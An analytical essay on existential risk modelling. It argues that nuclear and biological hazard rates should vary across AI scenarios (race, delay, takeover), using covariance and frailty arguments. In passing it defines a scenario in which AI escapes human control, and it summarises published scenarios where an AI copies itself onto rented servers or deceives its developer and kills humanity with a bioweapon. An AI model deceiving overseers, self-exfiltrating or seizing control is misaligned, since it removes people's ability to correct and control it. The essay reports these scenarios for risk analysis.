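# Hazard rates that differ between AI scenarios: the independence assumption in models of nuclear, biological and climate risk

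## What these models calculate and where they assume independence

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The researchers who study such catastrophes and the foundations that fund work to prevent them mostly worry about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and AI. Because money and skilled people are scarce, they have to decide, for example, whether a hotline between two nuclear powers is worth more than a network that looks for new viruses in sewage.

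AI complicates that comparison even for a funder who has no plans to work on AI. Many researchers expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a few decades or much sooner. Once it exists, nuclear weapons and pathogens might stop being a threat because capable, well-behaved AI systems help to keep the peace and catch outbreaks early. They might also stop mattering because AI systems have escaped human control and people no longer decide anything. In both cases, a programme against nuclear war is useful only in the years before the transition, so the funder has to work out how much it is still worth.

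Modellers split the future into a few paths that AI development could take, estimate the programme's value on each path, and average the results. They also need a yearly probability of nuclear war, and many of them use the same one on every path, which assumes that this probability doesn't depend on how AI develops.

### Terms

The *hazard rate* of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of nuclear war is a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 99.5%. The *survival probability* over several years is the product of the yearly chances, so it is about 99.0% for two years and 95.1% for ten.

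("Survival" here only means that the catastrophe has not happened. Plenty of people would live through most nuclear wars, and civilisation might recover. So modellers also need a *severity factor*, the probability that a catastrophe, once it happens, permanently ruins humanity's prospects. With a severity factor of 10%, a 5% chance of nuclear war is a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe.)

An *AI scenario* is one of several mutually exclusive paths that AI development could take, each with a probability. In a *race scenario*, states or companies compete to build more capable AI quickly, and humans keep control. In a *delay scenario*, very capable AI arrives much later, whether because of an agreement, regulation, technical difficulty, war or economic disruption. In a *takeover scenario*, AI systems eventually escape human control permanently, unless a catastrophe happens first. Someone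 might assign these scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

Each scenario has an *exposure window*, the years during which a hazard can strike before the AI transition changes the situation. This window might be 15 years in a race and 50 in a delay. Each action also has a *conditional expected value* in each scenario, which is what the action is worth on average if that scenario occurs.

### The standard calculation

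The simplest version uses a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear war before it arrives is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, about 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, about 7%.

If a funder comes to expect AI in 15 years instead of 50, the nuclear problem appears to shrink by two thirds, even though the world's arsenals and politics have not changed. The same reasoning shrinks the apparent risk from pandemics, asteroids and everything else on the list except AI.

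"15 years away" has to mean 15 years away *if no nuclear war comes first*, since a war would presumably wreck chip factories and power grids and push the date back. The argument also assumes a sharp break at the transition, after which earlier work on nuclear risk no longer matters. That is plausible but hardly certain. Countries, religions and political movements survived the Industrial Revolution, and earlier campaigns for democracy or the abolition of slavery had effects that lasted well beyond it. A habit of nuclear restraint might also outlast the transition, in which case the calculation leaves out some of the programme's value.

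The fuller version adds the scenarios. Suppose a programme cuts the nuclear hazard rate by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45% a year, for as long as the window lasts. For each scenario the modeller works out how far the programme lowers the chance of war within the window, multiplies by the severity factor, and multiplies again by the value of the future that humanity would go on to have in that scenario. This gives the conditional expected value. Weighting each one by its scenario's probability and adding up gives the answer:

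value of the programme = sum over scenarios of p × [(1 − h′)ᵀ − (1 − h)ᵀ] × k × V

Here p is the scenario's probability, h and h′ are the hazard rates without and with the programme, T is the window in years, k is the severity factor and V is the value of the future. With a severity factor of 10%, a value of 1 for a future under human control and 0 for one after a takeover, the illustrative numbers come out like this:

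| | Race | Delay | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Exposure window | 15 years | 50 years | 15 years |
| Hazard rate without the programme | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of nuclear war without the programme | 7.2% | 22.2% | 7.2% |
| Chance of nuclear war with the programme | 6.5% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| Conditional expected value | 0.070% | 0.198% | 0 |
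| Contribution to the total | 0.035% | 0.059% | 0 |

The programme is worth about 0.094% of a good future, which is a lot if the future is as big as some philosophers think. The delay scenario has a probability of only 30% but accounts for 63% of the value, purely because its window is longer. The takeover scenario adds nothing, because this measure counts only the long-run future, which is lost in that scenario anyway. It leaves out the benefit of avoiding a nuclear war to people alive in those 15 years.

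The row to watch is the third one, where the same 0.5% appears three times.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a more general form in which every year has its own risk and its own value. The value of a world is the sum, over all years, of that year's value times the probability of surviving to enjoy it. The value of an action is the difference between the value of the world with it and without it. Earlier models of this kind used a constant risk and counted in centuries, so they could not represent AI arriving in ten years' time. Muñoz Morán counts in years and lets the user choose how long a reduction in risk *persists*. A law might reduce risk for five years before the next government repeals it, while an asteroid shield might do so for thousands of years.

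The 22%-and-7% argument depends heavily on how long the nuclear programme's effects last. Suppose the programme works for five years and then lapses. It would lower the chance of war by 0.23 percentage points over the 15-year window and by 0.20 points over the 50-year window. The reduction is now slightly larger over the shorter window, because a longer window leaves more time for a war after the programme has ended. So short AI timelines (an early expected arrival of transformative AI) reduce the value of work on nuclear risk only if the work's effects would have outlasted the short window.

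### What published models assume about other hazards

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks whether humanity should want superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) to come sooner or later. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could have prevented. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence arriving in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

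To estimate the risk added by waiting, McAleese uses *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. McAleese adds a similarly small amount for pandemics and arrives at roughly 0.003% a year. By this estimate, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese remarks that humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk of this kind.

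The qualification "of this sort" matters because the 0.003% covers only *state risks*, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. McAleese follows a distinction between these and *step risks*, which spike when a dangerous technology arrives. Engineered pandemics count as a step risk, at 1 in 30 for the century, alongside two catch-all categories at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. McAleese combines the three, "assuming these risks are independent", to get about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 8% would be about 0.08% a year, more than twenty-five times the state-risk figure. McAleese therefore becomes much less sure, and allows that speeding up AI might lower total risk if the step risks are large enough or growing.

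In this calculation, a decade's delay in superintelligence adds ten times 0.003% to the risk, whether it happens under a treaty between friendly powers or in the middle of a cold war. McAleese acknowledges some effects that the calculation leaves out. A war between great powers, or even worse relations between them, could intensify technological competition and so make AI more dangerous. Climate damage could do the same by feeding conflict over resources.

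The newer model, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), lumps the hazards together more completely. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want AGI (artificial general intelligence), counting only how long and how well they themselves can expect to live. Before AGI, the model has a single hazard, which is an average person's chance of dying in a given year. Bostrom sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, because average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. The 2.5% includes deaths from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change along with all other deaths, so the model has no separate terms for these risks.

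That is more reasonable for Bostrom's purpose than it sounds. If nuclear war had an annual hazard rate of 0.5% and killed a tenth of humanity, it would add 0.05 percentage points to each person's annual risk of dying. This is one fiftieth of the total risk, and far less than the risk from old age.

After a successful launch, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today. The best time to launch depends on how risky AGI is at the start, how fast safety work reduces that risk, and the background death rate. In the simplest version, with an initial risk of 50% that shrinks by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. Although the background death rate is not the model's main subject, doubling it to 5% shortens the wait to a little over four years.

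Bostrom holds the death rate constant, except that it may jump to 1 in 20 or fall to 1 in 1,400 once AGI is technically possible but not yet in general use. He thinks a dramatic change around that time would more likely be for the worse, because specialised AI might spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. But each variant applies the same change to all eight of the paper's scenarios, which differ in how many years AGI takes and how quickly safety work advances, so the hazard depends on the stage AI has reached and not on the path that led there. Bostrom does distinguish between paths in the text, where he writes that medical breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is decades off, that a campaign for a pause might intensify competition between states, and that quarrels about cheating on an international pause might lead to conflict.

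At least one recent note is an exception. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two researchers say a decision should account for both how probable each scenario is and how much good an action does if that scenario holds. They estimate only the second, and they let the risk of other catastrophes vary between scenarios. Conditional on no AI takeover and no extreme concentration of power, one researcher puts the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century or so at 97%, 96% and 95% for the three scenarios. The other puts it at 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%, which means the risk triples between the shortest timeline and the longest.

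The second set of estimates does not quite show that hazard rates differ between the scenarios. The three dates are about two, ten and twenty years from early 2026, and a fixed risk of 1.2% plus a constant 0.165% for every year before automation reproduces the estimates almost exactly. The researchers' stated reasons go beyond the length of the wait, and include more time to prepare defences against bioweapons and a takeoff so sudden that a rival state has no time to consider war. But different cumulative risks are not evidence of different rates, since the 22% and the 7% both come from the same annual rate of 0.5%.

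### Three kinds of independence

People who say that such a model "assumes independence" may mean any of three things.

**Independence between years.** Multiplying 0.995 by itself 50 times assumes that a quiet year is no evidence about the next one. That is doubtful for nuclear war, because tension tends to last from one year to the next and nobody knows the true rate. Suppose the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is still 0.5%, but the 50-year risk is 20.6% instead of 22.2%, because every quiet year makes the lower rate more likely. The correction is fairly small, given that the two rates differ ninefold.

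**Independence between hazards.** McAleese combines the step risks by assuming that the hazards are independent. Under that assumption, risks of 1 in 30, 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 give a total of 8.4%. If the three catastrophes were mutually exclusive, the total would be 8.7%. If they overlapped as much as possible, with the same badly run worlds suffering all of them, it would be only 3.3%. A nuclear war that ruined hospitals and laboratories, for example, would create some overlap.

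Modellers who assume **independence between a hazard and the AI scenario** use the same yearly chance of nuclear war whether the world is in an AI race, in a delay or on its way to a takeover. They apply a *pooled hazard rate*, usually an average over the scenarios, to every scenario. Ord's nuclear figure is such an average, because his single probability for the century covers possible centuries with an AI race and possible centuries without one. The alternative is a *scenario-specific hazard rate*, the rate given that a particular scenario holds.

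The three independence assumptions are easy to confuse, partly because when a hazard depends on the scenario, the other two assumptions can appear to fail as well. Suppose an AI race makes both nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely each year, but the years and the hazards are independent within any one scenario. An analyst who averages over the scenarios will then find that wars and pandemics go together, and that quiet years predict more quiet years, because the scenario is a hidden common cause. It affects the hazards through *drivers*, which are features of the world such as great-power tension, access to the means of making pathogens, or the capacity of states to respond.

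An AI scenario can affect a hazard by changing the length of the window of risk or by changing the yearly rate, and the standard calculation already includes the first effect. A race shortens the window but may also raise the rate, in which case the two effects pull in opposite directions. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues for both effects. It places the biological danger in the interval between AI good enough to speed up biology and AI powerful enough to shut the danger down. A short interval gives an engineered plague little time to appear, but it also gives people little time to make AI safe, so AI-enhanced biological risk is lowest where the risk of takeover is highest. The essay also argues that AI-accelerated science is more dangerous per unit of time, which is a claim about the rate. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement,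 but if either is right, biological risk and AI scenarios are not independent in any useful sense, and a pooled rate can represent only the claim about the window.

Muñoz Morán's general formula allows hazard rates to differ between scenarios, because it defines each scenario as a combination of a path for risk and a path for value. The report leaves the probability of each scenario to later work. Modellers who pool hazard rates across scenarios do so by choice, since the mathematics doesn't require it.

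### Why modellers use one rate anyway

Modellers have decent reasons to assume that each hazard rate is the same in every AI scenario, mainly that there is almost no data from which to estimate separate rates. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no AI race of the relevant kind has yet finished, let alone enough of them to estimate how often war occurs during one. Even the overall rate for each hazard is largely a matter of judgement. Three hazards require three such judgements if their rates are the same in every scenario, nine if the rates differ across three scenarios, and eighteen if each rate also changes once at some level of AI capability. The Forethought researchers, who tried to vary their estimates by scenario, call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that on a different day they could easily have ranked the timelines differently.

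A constant rate makes a model more transparent. Anyone can check 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ on a phone and then dispute the 0.5%. If a model has eighteen adjustable rates, a modeler could bias the result through any of them, and readers will have trouble telling which ones produced it. A constant rate also keeps the algebra simple enough to solve by hand, which is how Bostrom gets a formula for the best launch date in the simplest case.

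Pooling is harmless for some questions. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) suggests folding all the other existential risks into the discount factor, the number economists use to mark down future welfare, and adds that the results will hardly change if those risks are small. That seems right, because another 0.1% of risk a year would lower the weight on life ten years from now by about 1%. McAleese's comparison for state risks is even more robust. If delay came with a *hazard multiplier* of ten, meaning that it raised every one of those rates to ten times the baseline, a year of safety research would still remove about thirty times as much risk as the year's wait added.

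In both of these cases, though, the nuclear rate is a background input and the modeller is mainly interested in AI. For a funder estimating the value of a nuclear programme, the result depends directly on that rate. If the true rate in the race scenario is 1% a year rather than 0.5%, a programme that removes a tenth of it is worth almost 1.9 times as much in that scenario, and modelling AI timelines more carefully will not reveal the difference.

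## What goes wrong when one hazard rate is used for every scenario

The value of a programme to reduce nuclear risk depends on how likely a nuclear war is and how good the future it would destroy is. Both may differ between AI scenarios. A model that uses one pooled hazard rate varies the value of the future but holds the likelihood of war fixed, which gives the wrong answer if the two are correlated. The answer can also be wrong because the hazard rate varies with the length of the exposure window, or because nobody knows the rate.

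### Hazard and value

As before, h is the yearly hazard rate of nuclear war and V is the value of the future, which is 1 for a good future and 0 after a takeover. To simplify the arithmetic, we consider a single year and assume that a war always destroys the whole future (a severity factor of 1). The expected loss in any one scenario is then h × V. The funder needs the average of this loss over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, which is written E[hV].

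A modeller who pools averages the hazard rates to get E[h], averages the values to get E[V], and multiplies the two averages. To see what this leaves out, define the *covariance* of h and V as the average of (h − E[h]) × (V − E[V]). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term gives E[hV] − E[h]E[V], so

E[hV] = E[h] × E[V] + Cov(h, V)

The term E[h] × E[V] is the pooled answer, and the covariance is the error. A scenario adds to the covariance when its hazard and the value of its future are both above average or both below average, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The covariance is positive when scenarios with better futures tend to have higher hazards, negative when those with worse futures do, and zero when hazard and value have no linear relationship.

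Suppose there is a 50% chance of a world worth 1 and a 50% chance of a takeover world worth 0, and the average hazard rate is 0.2% a year.

| | Rate in good worlds | Rate in takeover worlds | Pooled answer | True answer | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good worlds are more dangerous | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% | +0.05% |
| Takeover worlds are more dangerous | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.10% | 0.05% | −0.05% |

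The pooled model estimates the same loss in both rows because the average hazard and the average value are the same. But the true loss is three times as large in the top row as in the bottom row, where the pooled estimate is twice the true loss.

A nuclear programme that prevents a tenth of all wars can only help worlds in which a war was going to happen. With rates of 0.3% in good worlds and 0.1% in bad ones, three quarters of those worlds are good, so the average future the programme rescues is worth 0.75. The pooled calculation gives 0.5 because it averages over all worlds, including the great majority that were never going to have a war.

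With values of exactly 1 and 0, the hazard rate in takeover worlds does not affect the true answer. The modeller therefore needs the yearly chance of nuclear war *on the assumption that AI goes well*. Asking experts for the chance of nuclear war this century gives the wrong input, because the question leaves out that assumption.

Using the pooled rate can make the answer too low by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of good worlds, even if every war happens in a good world. That factor is 2 here, and 1.25 if takeover has a probability of 20%. But the pooled rate can make the answer too high by any factor, since the rate in good worlds could be close to zero while the average stays at 0.2%.

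When the futures have more than two possible values, the ratio of the true answer to the pooled one is 1 + r × c(h) × c(V), where r is the correlation between hazard and value, and each c is a standard deviation divided by its mean. In the top row of the table, r is 1, c(h) is 0.5 and c(V) is 1, so the factor is 1.5. If a takeover future were worth 0.2 instead of 0, c(V) would fall to two thirds and the factor to 1.33. The error is therefore large only if hazard and value both vary widely and are correlated.

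(A severity factor below 1 scales both answers equally, provided that it is the same in every scenario. If governments in a race would be worse at feeding people after a war, say, then the severity factor belongs inside the average with h and V.)

Terrorism risk analysts have already debated this problem. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) objected that the formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its components, and Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that leaving them out can reverse the risk rankings. A reversed ranking matters more to a funder than an error in the level of risk, and it can easily happen with AI scenarios. Suppose nuclear war has the rates from the top row, 0.3% in good worlds and 0.1% in takeover worlds, while engineered pandemics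 have rates of 0.1% in good worlds and 0.4% in takeover worlds, perhaps because the same carelessness lets both pathogens and AI systems escape. The pooled model ranks pandemics first, with a loss of 0.125% a year against 0.10% for nuclear war. The true figures are 0.05% for pandemics and 0.15% for nuclear war, so nuclear war should rank first.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence, were close to the state of the art. It rejected simply multiplying these factors for terrorism, where they are not independent because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can choose a badly guarded building. The council allowed that analysts could in principle estimate each factor conditional on the others and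 still multiply. For AI scenarios, that means giving each scenario its own hazard rate before multiplying and adding.

But the council also warned about feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others. These are harder to represent with conditional estimates. For example, a treaty that calmed relations between two nuclear powers might also make an AI race less likely. A modeller who adjusted only the hazard rates would miss the part of the treaty's value that comes from changing the scenario probabilities.

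A product of averages can still be correct if one of the averages is conditional. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Because F is conditional on survival, S × F is sound as a total. But multiplying a programme's gain in S by an unchanged F overstates the programme's value if the worlds it rescues have worse prospects than those that would have survived anyway, because F then falls as S rises. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* makes the related point that interventions differ in how they affect the value of the future given survival, so their worth is not proportional to how much they raise the probability of survival.

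### Hazard and window length

In the standard calculation, cumulative risk falls from 22% to 7% when AI is 15 years away instead of 50, but only because the yearly rate is held at 0.5%. If a 15-year timeline comes with a fast-moving race between frightened rivals and a rate of 1.5% a year, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.985¹⁵, or 20.3%, which eliminates nearly all of the reduction. At 1.66% a year, a bit more than three times the original rate, there would be no reduction.

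The same goes for the value of prevention. If the hazard rate is 1.5% a year, a programme that cuts it by a tenth lowers the chance of war over 15 years by 1.8 percentage points, close to the 2.0 points it achieves over 50 years at 0.5%. So if a funder dropped nuclear work because AI was coming sooner, that work might still have been almost as valuable as before.

There is some reason to expect short windows and high hazard rates to go together. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very rapid change during an AI takeoff raises the risk of war. The situation may become so unstable that a state has a rational motive to strike, and leaders may also blunder into a war that serves nobody's interests. This argument supports a higher rate but doesn't establish a factor of three.

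If the factor is about three, averaging the two rates gives some odd results. The table gives the chance of nuclear war when the short and long windows are equally likely.

| | 15-year window | 50-year window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-specific rates, 1.5% and 0.5% | 20.3% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| Pooled rate, simple average, 1.0% | 14.0% | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Pooled rate, weighted by years of exposure, 0.73% | 10.4% | 30.7% | 20.6% |

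The simple average overstates the total because it applies half of the dangerous scenario's high rate to the scenario with far more years. As before, the error comes from covariance, here between the hazard rate and the number of years. Weighting each rate by its years of exposure brings the total close to the correct value, but both pooled rates still put about three quarters of the risk in the 50-year window, which actually contains just over half. A funder using either rate to choose between a hotline that works next year and a treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate would favour the treaty far too much.

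The correlation could also run the other way. A cold war that severely restricts the chip trade might cause the delay, so that the longer window has the higher rate. With annual rates of 0.5% for 15 years and 1.5% for 50 years, the average risk across the two scenarios is 30.1%, and the simple pooled rate of 1.0% now understates it.

### Averaging over time

Even when all scenarios have the same window and equally good futures, so that neither covariance exists, a constant average rate is slightly wrong over many years, as in the earlier mix of 0.1% and 0.9% worlds. Each equal increase in the hazard rate h reduces the chance of survival, (1 − h)ᵀ, by less than the one before. The average survival of a safe world and a dangerous one is therefore higher than the survival of a world with the average rate. If the rates are constant within each scenario, a pooled rate always overstates the cumulative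 risk.

| Years | Risk at a constant 0.5% | Risk with an even mix of 0.1% and 0.9% | Share of surviving worlds with the low rate | Average rate among surviving worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 52% | 0.48% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 20.6% | 60% | 0.42% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 69% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 50.9% | 83% | 0.23% |

The average rate falls in this example even though no individual world becomes safer. Wars remove the dangerous worlds faster, so low-hazard worlds make up a growing share of those left without a war.

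Demographers call a person's susceptibility to dying, relative to others of the same age, *frailty*. Frailer people tend to die earlier, so the survivors of a generation are less frail on average than the generation was at birth. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables that allow for these differences. It finds that standard methods, which ignore them, overestimate how much health and safety measures could increase life expectancy.

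The same bias appears in the nuclear example. Over 50 years, a programme that cuts the rate by a tenth lowers the risk by 1.98 percentage points if the rate is a constant 0.5%, but by only 1.72 points in the mixture. Of the worlds it saves, 86% are high-hazard. If those are also the worlds that would end in takeover, the covariance between hazard and value matters again, and most of the futures saved are worth little.

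Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The fall could reflect gradual reform, but it could also occur if there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate. If four fifths of the prisoners have a rate of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest have a rate of 0.01, the overall rate starts at 0.05. It then falls towards 0.01 without any change in individual behaviour, because the incorrigible reoffend sooner and leave the group still being counted.

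In AI scenarios, possible worlds take the place of prisoners, and nuclear war takes the place of reoffending. There is only one actual world, so nobody will see the dangerous worlds drop out, and the mixture describes what a forecaster doesn't know. The same mathematics still applies, because demographers can read a population's survival curve as the prospects of one newborn picked at random, and a forecaster in 2026 is in much the same position, with one world of unknown frailty.

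Vaupel and Yashin show in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* that average frailty falls at a rate equal to the baseline hazard times the variance of frailty among the survivors. If each world's hazard is constant, the average hazard rate therefore falls each year by the variance of the rates among the surviving worlds. In the nuclear example, each rate is 0.4 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.004², or 0.000016, and the average falls by 0.0016 percentage points a year. Over fifty years, that lowers the average from 0.50% to 0.42%, as in the table.

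The correction is small because nuclear war is rare at these rates. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, give a medical example in which the effect is larger. Half the untreated patients have a hazard of 0.1 and half have a hazard of 0.5, so the average starts at 0.3. By time 5, only 12% of the survivors belong to the high-risk half, and the average hazard has dropped to about 0.15. Bartlett and colleagues stress that they chose a common event and a large difference in hazard to make the effect visible, and that it shrinks when events are rare or the differences are modest.

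In their example, the treatment halves every patient's hazard. Yet at time 5 the hazard in the treated group is about 0.7 times that in the untreated group, because the treatment has kept more of the high-risk patients alive. Likewise, if a nuclear programme halved the rate in every scenario, an analyst who compared average rates without separating the scenarios would find that it seemed to grow less effective over the decades.

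The correction for nuclear war can be large over longer periods and at higher rates. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares a fixed yearly probability with a model that starts with an uncertain probability and lowers it after each year without a nuclear war. With the post's more realistic inputs, the fixed rate gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within a hundred years, and the uncertain rate gives 57%.

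How far the risk falls depends on the spread of possible rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates a 1998 result by Sozou. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are most likely and very high ones are possible, then the chance of survival to time t is 1/(1 + kt). Survival follows an exponential curve only if the rate is known for certain. With a mean rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 17% under Sozou's formula, but under 1% if the rate is known to be exactly 0.5%. Almost all of that 17% comes from worlds whose rates were very low.

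The same mathematics appears in the economics of discounting. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several scenarios with different interest rates and shows that one should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest rate in any scenario. Replacing interest rates with hazard rates, and discount factors with survival probabilities, gives the frailty result. Economists disputed the result for discounting because a seemingly equally valid calculation gave the opposite answer. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, resolved the dispute in favour of a falling rate, for people who plan their consumption optimally. Hazard rates raise no such puzzle, because the overall probability of survival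 is the average of the survival probabilities in each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is.

However, Weitzman assumes that an investment's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world, and that assumption is in doubt for a nuclear programme. If a modeller averages survival curves correctly and then multiplies the result by an average value of the future, the estimate accounts for frailty but ignores the covariance between survival and that value. Over a window of 15 or even 50 years, ignoring the covariance usually causes a larger error than ignoring frailty.

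### When a pooled rate does no harm

Some hazards have no connection with AI politics. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth during an AI race than during a delay. Until somebody can deflect asteroids, one rate is correct in every scenario, and the modeller only has to get the time windows right.

Pooling is still safe when the hazard rate varies, as long as nothing else in the calculation varies with it. For example, a government might care only about whether its citizens suffer a nuclear war in the next 15 years. The window and the importance of a war are then the same in every scenario, so both covariances are zero. The frailty effect remains, but for an even mix of 0.1% and 0.9% annual rates it only lowers the 15-year risk from 7.2% to 7.1%, and no one knows the rates anywhere near that precisely.

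It also matters how the programme changes the rate. The examples so far involve a *proportional* cut, which removes more risk when the rate is higher. A programme might instead remove a fixed amount, for instance by replacing a faulty warning system that causes 0.01 percentage points of risk a year whatever the politics. In a single year that programme is worth 0.01% of the average value of the future, and the rest of the hazard rate doesn't affect that value. Few programmes remove exactly the same amount of risk in every scenario. A false alarm is presumably more dangerous in a crisis, so even a faulty warning system causes more risk in a tense scenario than in a calm one.

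The frailty effect disappears if dangerous years occur at random. If a coin toss decided each year whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.9%, the risk over 50 years would be the same as with a constant rate of 0.5%. In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Newell and Pizer attribute the fall in long-run discount rates to persistent uncertainty, where a high rate now makes a high rate later more likely. Races and delays probably persist in this way, since each can last for years, but the effect would be weaker in a world that kept switching between them.

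Vaupel and Yashin make a more general case for ignoring differences. A mixed population has the same survival curve as some population of identical individuals whose shared death rate changes with age, so a researcher who wants only the total can use that one curve. This works for actuaries because they can draw the curve from millions of deaths. A forecaster of nuclear war in an AI race has no such record and would have to build the curve from guesses about each scenario, so the forecaster would still need to estimate the separate rates.

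Finally, a pooled model may be good enough to reject a programme. If takeover has a probability of 20%, futures are worth either 1 or 0, and the windows are equal, the true yearly loss is at most 1.25 times the pooled estimate. A programme whose benefits are half its costs on the pooled figures will therefore still fail on the correct ones, provided the average hazard rate is right. But passing on the pooled figures doesn't show that a programme is worthwhile, because the hazard rate in the good worlds might be a small fraction of the average.

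## Defining AI scenarios that hazard rates can be attached to

A modeller has to choose a set of scenarios before estimating a hazard rate for each one. Several groups published sets of AI scenarios in 2025 and 2026, but most of them wanted to help governments test policies, so their scenarios need some changes before they fit the standard calculation.

### Choosing the scenarios

The standard calculation works only if every possible world belongs to exactly one scenario. The scenarios must also differ in something that affects the hazards, or there is no point in giving them separate hazard rates.

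It helps to start from the drivers of the hazard rates when defining scenarios. The three that matter most here are access to biological weapons (how many people could make or obtain a dangerous pathogen), great-power tension, and state capacity, meaning how well governments can prevent a catastrophe or limit the damage. Two worlds with different leading AI companies can share a scenario if their drivers, exposure windows and futures are about the same. But if only one of them is on the brink of war, they need separate scenarios, even if transformative AI arrives in the same year in both.

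A short tree of questions takes care of overlap and coverage:

1. Does transformative AI arrive before a cut-off year, say 2045?
2. If it does, do states or companies race to build it? If it doesn't, what mainly held it up?
3. Do humans keep control afterwards?

The modeller gives each answer a probability, conditional on the answers before it, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch, so that the totals for all branches add up to 100%. The cut-off year is arbitrary and applying the word "mainly" takes judgement, so the modeller should fix the year and define the word before estimating any rates. The tree also includes a branch that is easy to forget, in which AI arrives early without much of a race, perhaps because governments cooperate or one project is far ahead.

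### What the published scenarios specify

*The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits, and in "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", governments start to cooperate after an AI system copies itself onto rented servers. In "Arms race", the United States and China run secret national projects, and in "Take-off", AI systems take over their own development.

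To define AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine, including guardrails against misuse, US–China rivalry, a multilateral safety agreement, and powerful open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download). Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The researchers removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

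This covers biological access and great-power tension fairly well. State capacity isn't one of the nine factors, though it comes up in the stories. The discarded combinations are a bigger problem for a modeller.

The researchers left out scenarios with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse gives policymakers more to plan for. That makes sense for a planning exercise, but a modeller who spread 100% of the probability over the remaining scenarios would overstate biological risk, because the omitted ones are those where open models turned out fairly harmless. The researchers also dropped a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry and a global economic crisis from the nine factors, as "upstream" causes of the others. A hazard model needs such causes, since a blockade of Taiwan could both slow AI and raise the risk of nuclear war.

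The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The global cooperation score is a fair proxy for great-power tension. The security score combines malicious use with AI systems that evade control, so it can't be used as a proxy for biological access. State capacity has no score, although one scenario describes falling tax revenue and rising welfare costs. The scenarios are explicitly not mutually exclusive, and the real future may contain parts of each or move from one to another. A modeller would have to redefine them so that they don't overlap before assigning them probabilities.

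*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a single path to late 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the leading American developer continues with an AI system that has been deceiving it, and the system eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its AI projects, brings in outside researchers, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. Superintelligence still arrives very soon in this ending, so despite its name it is not a delay scenario.

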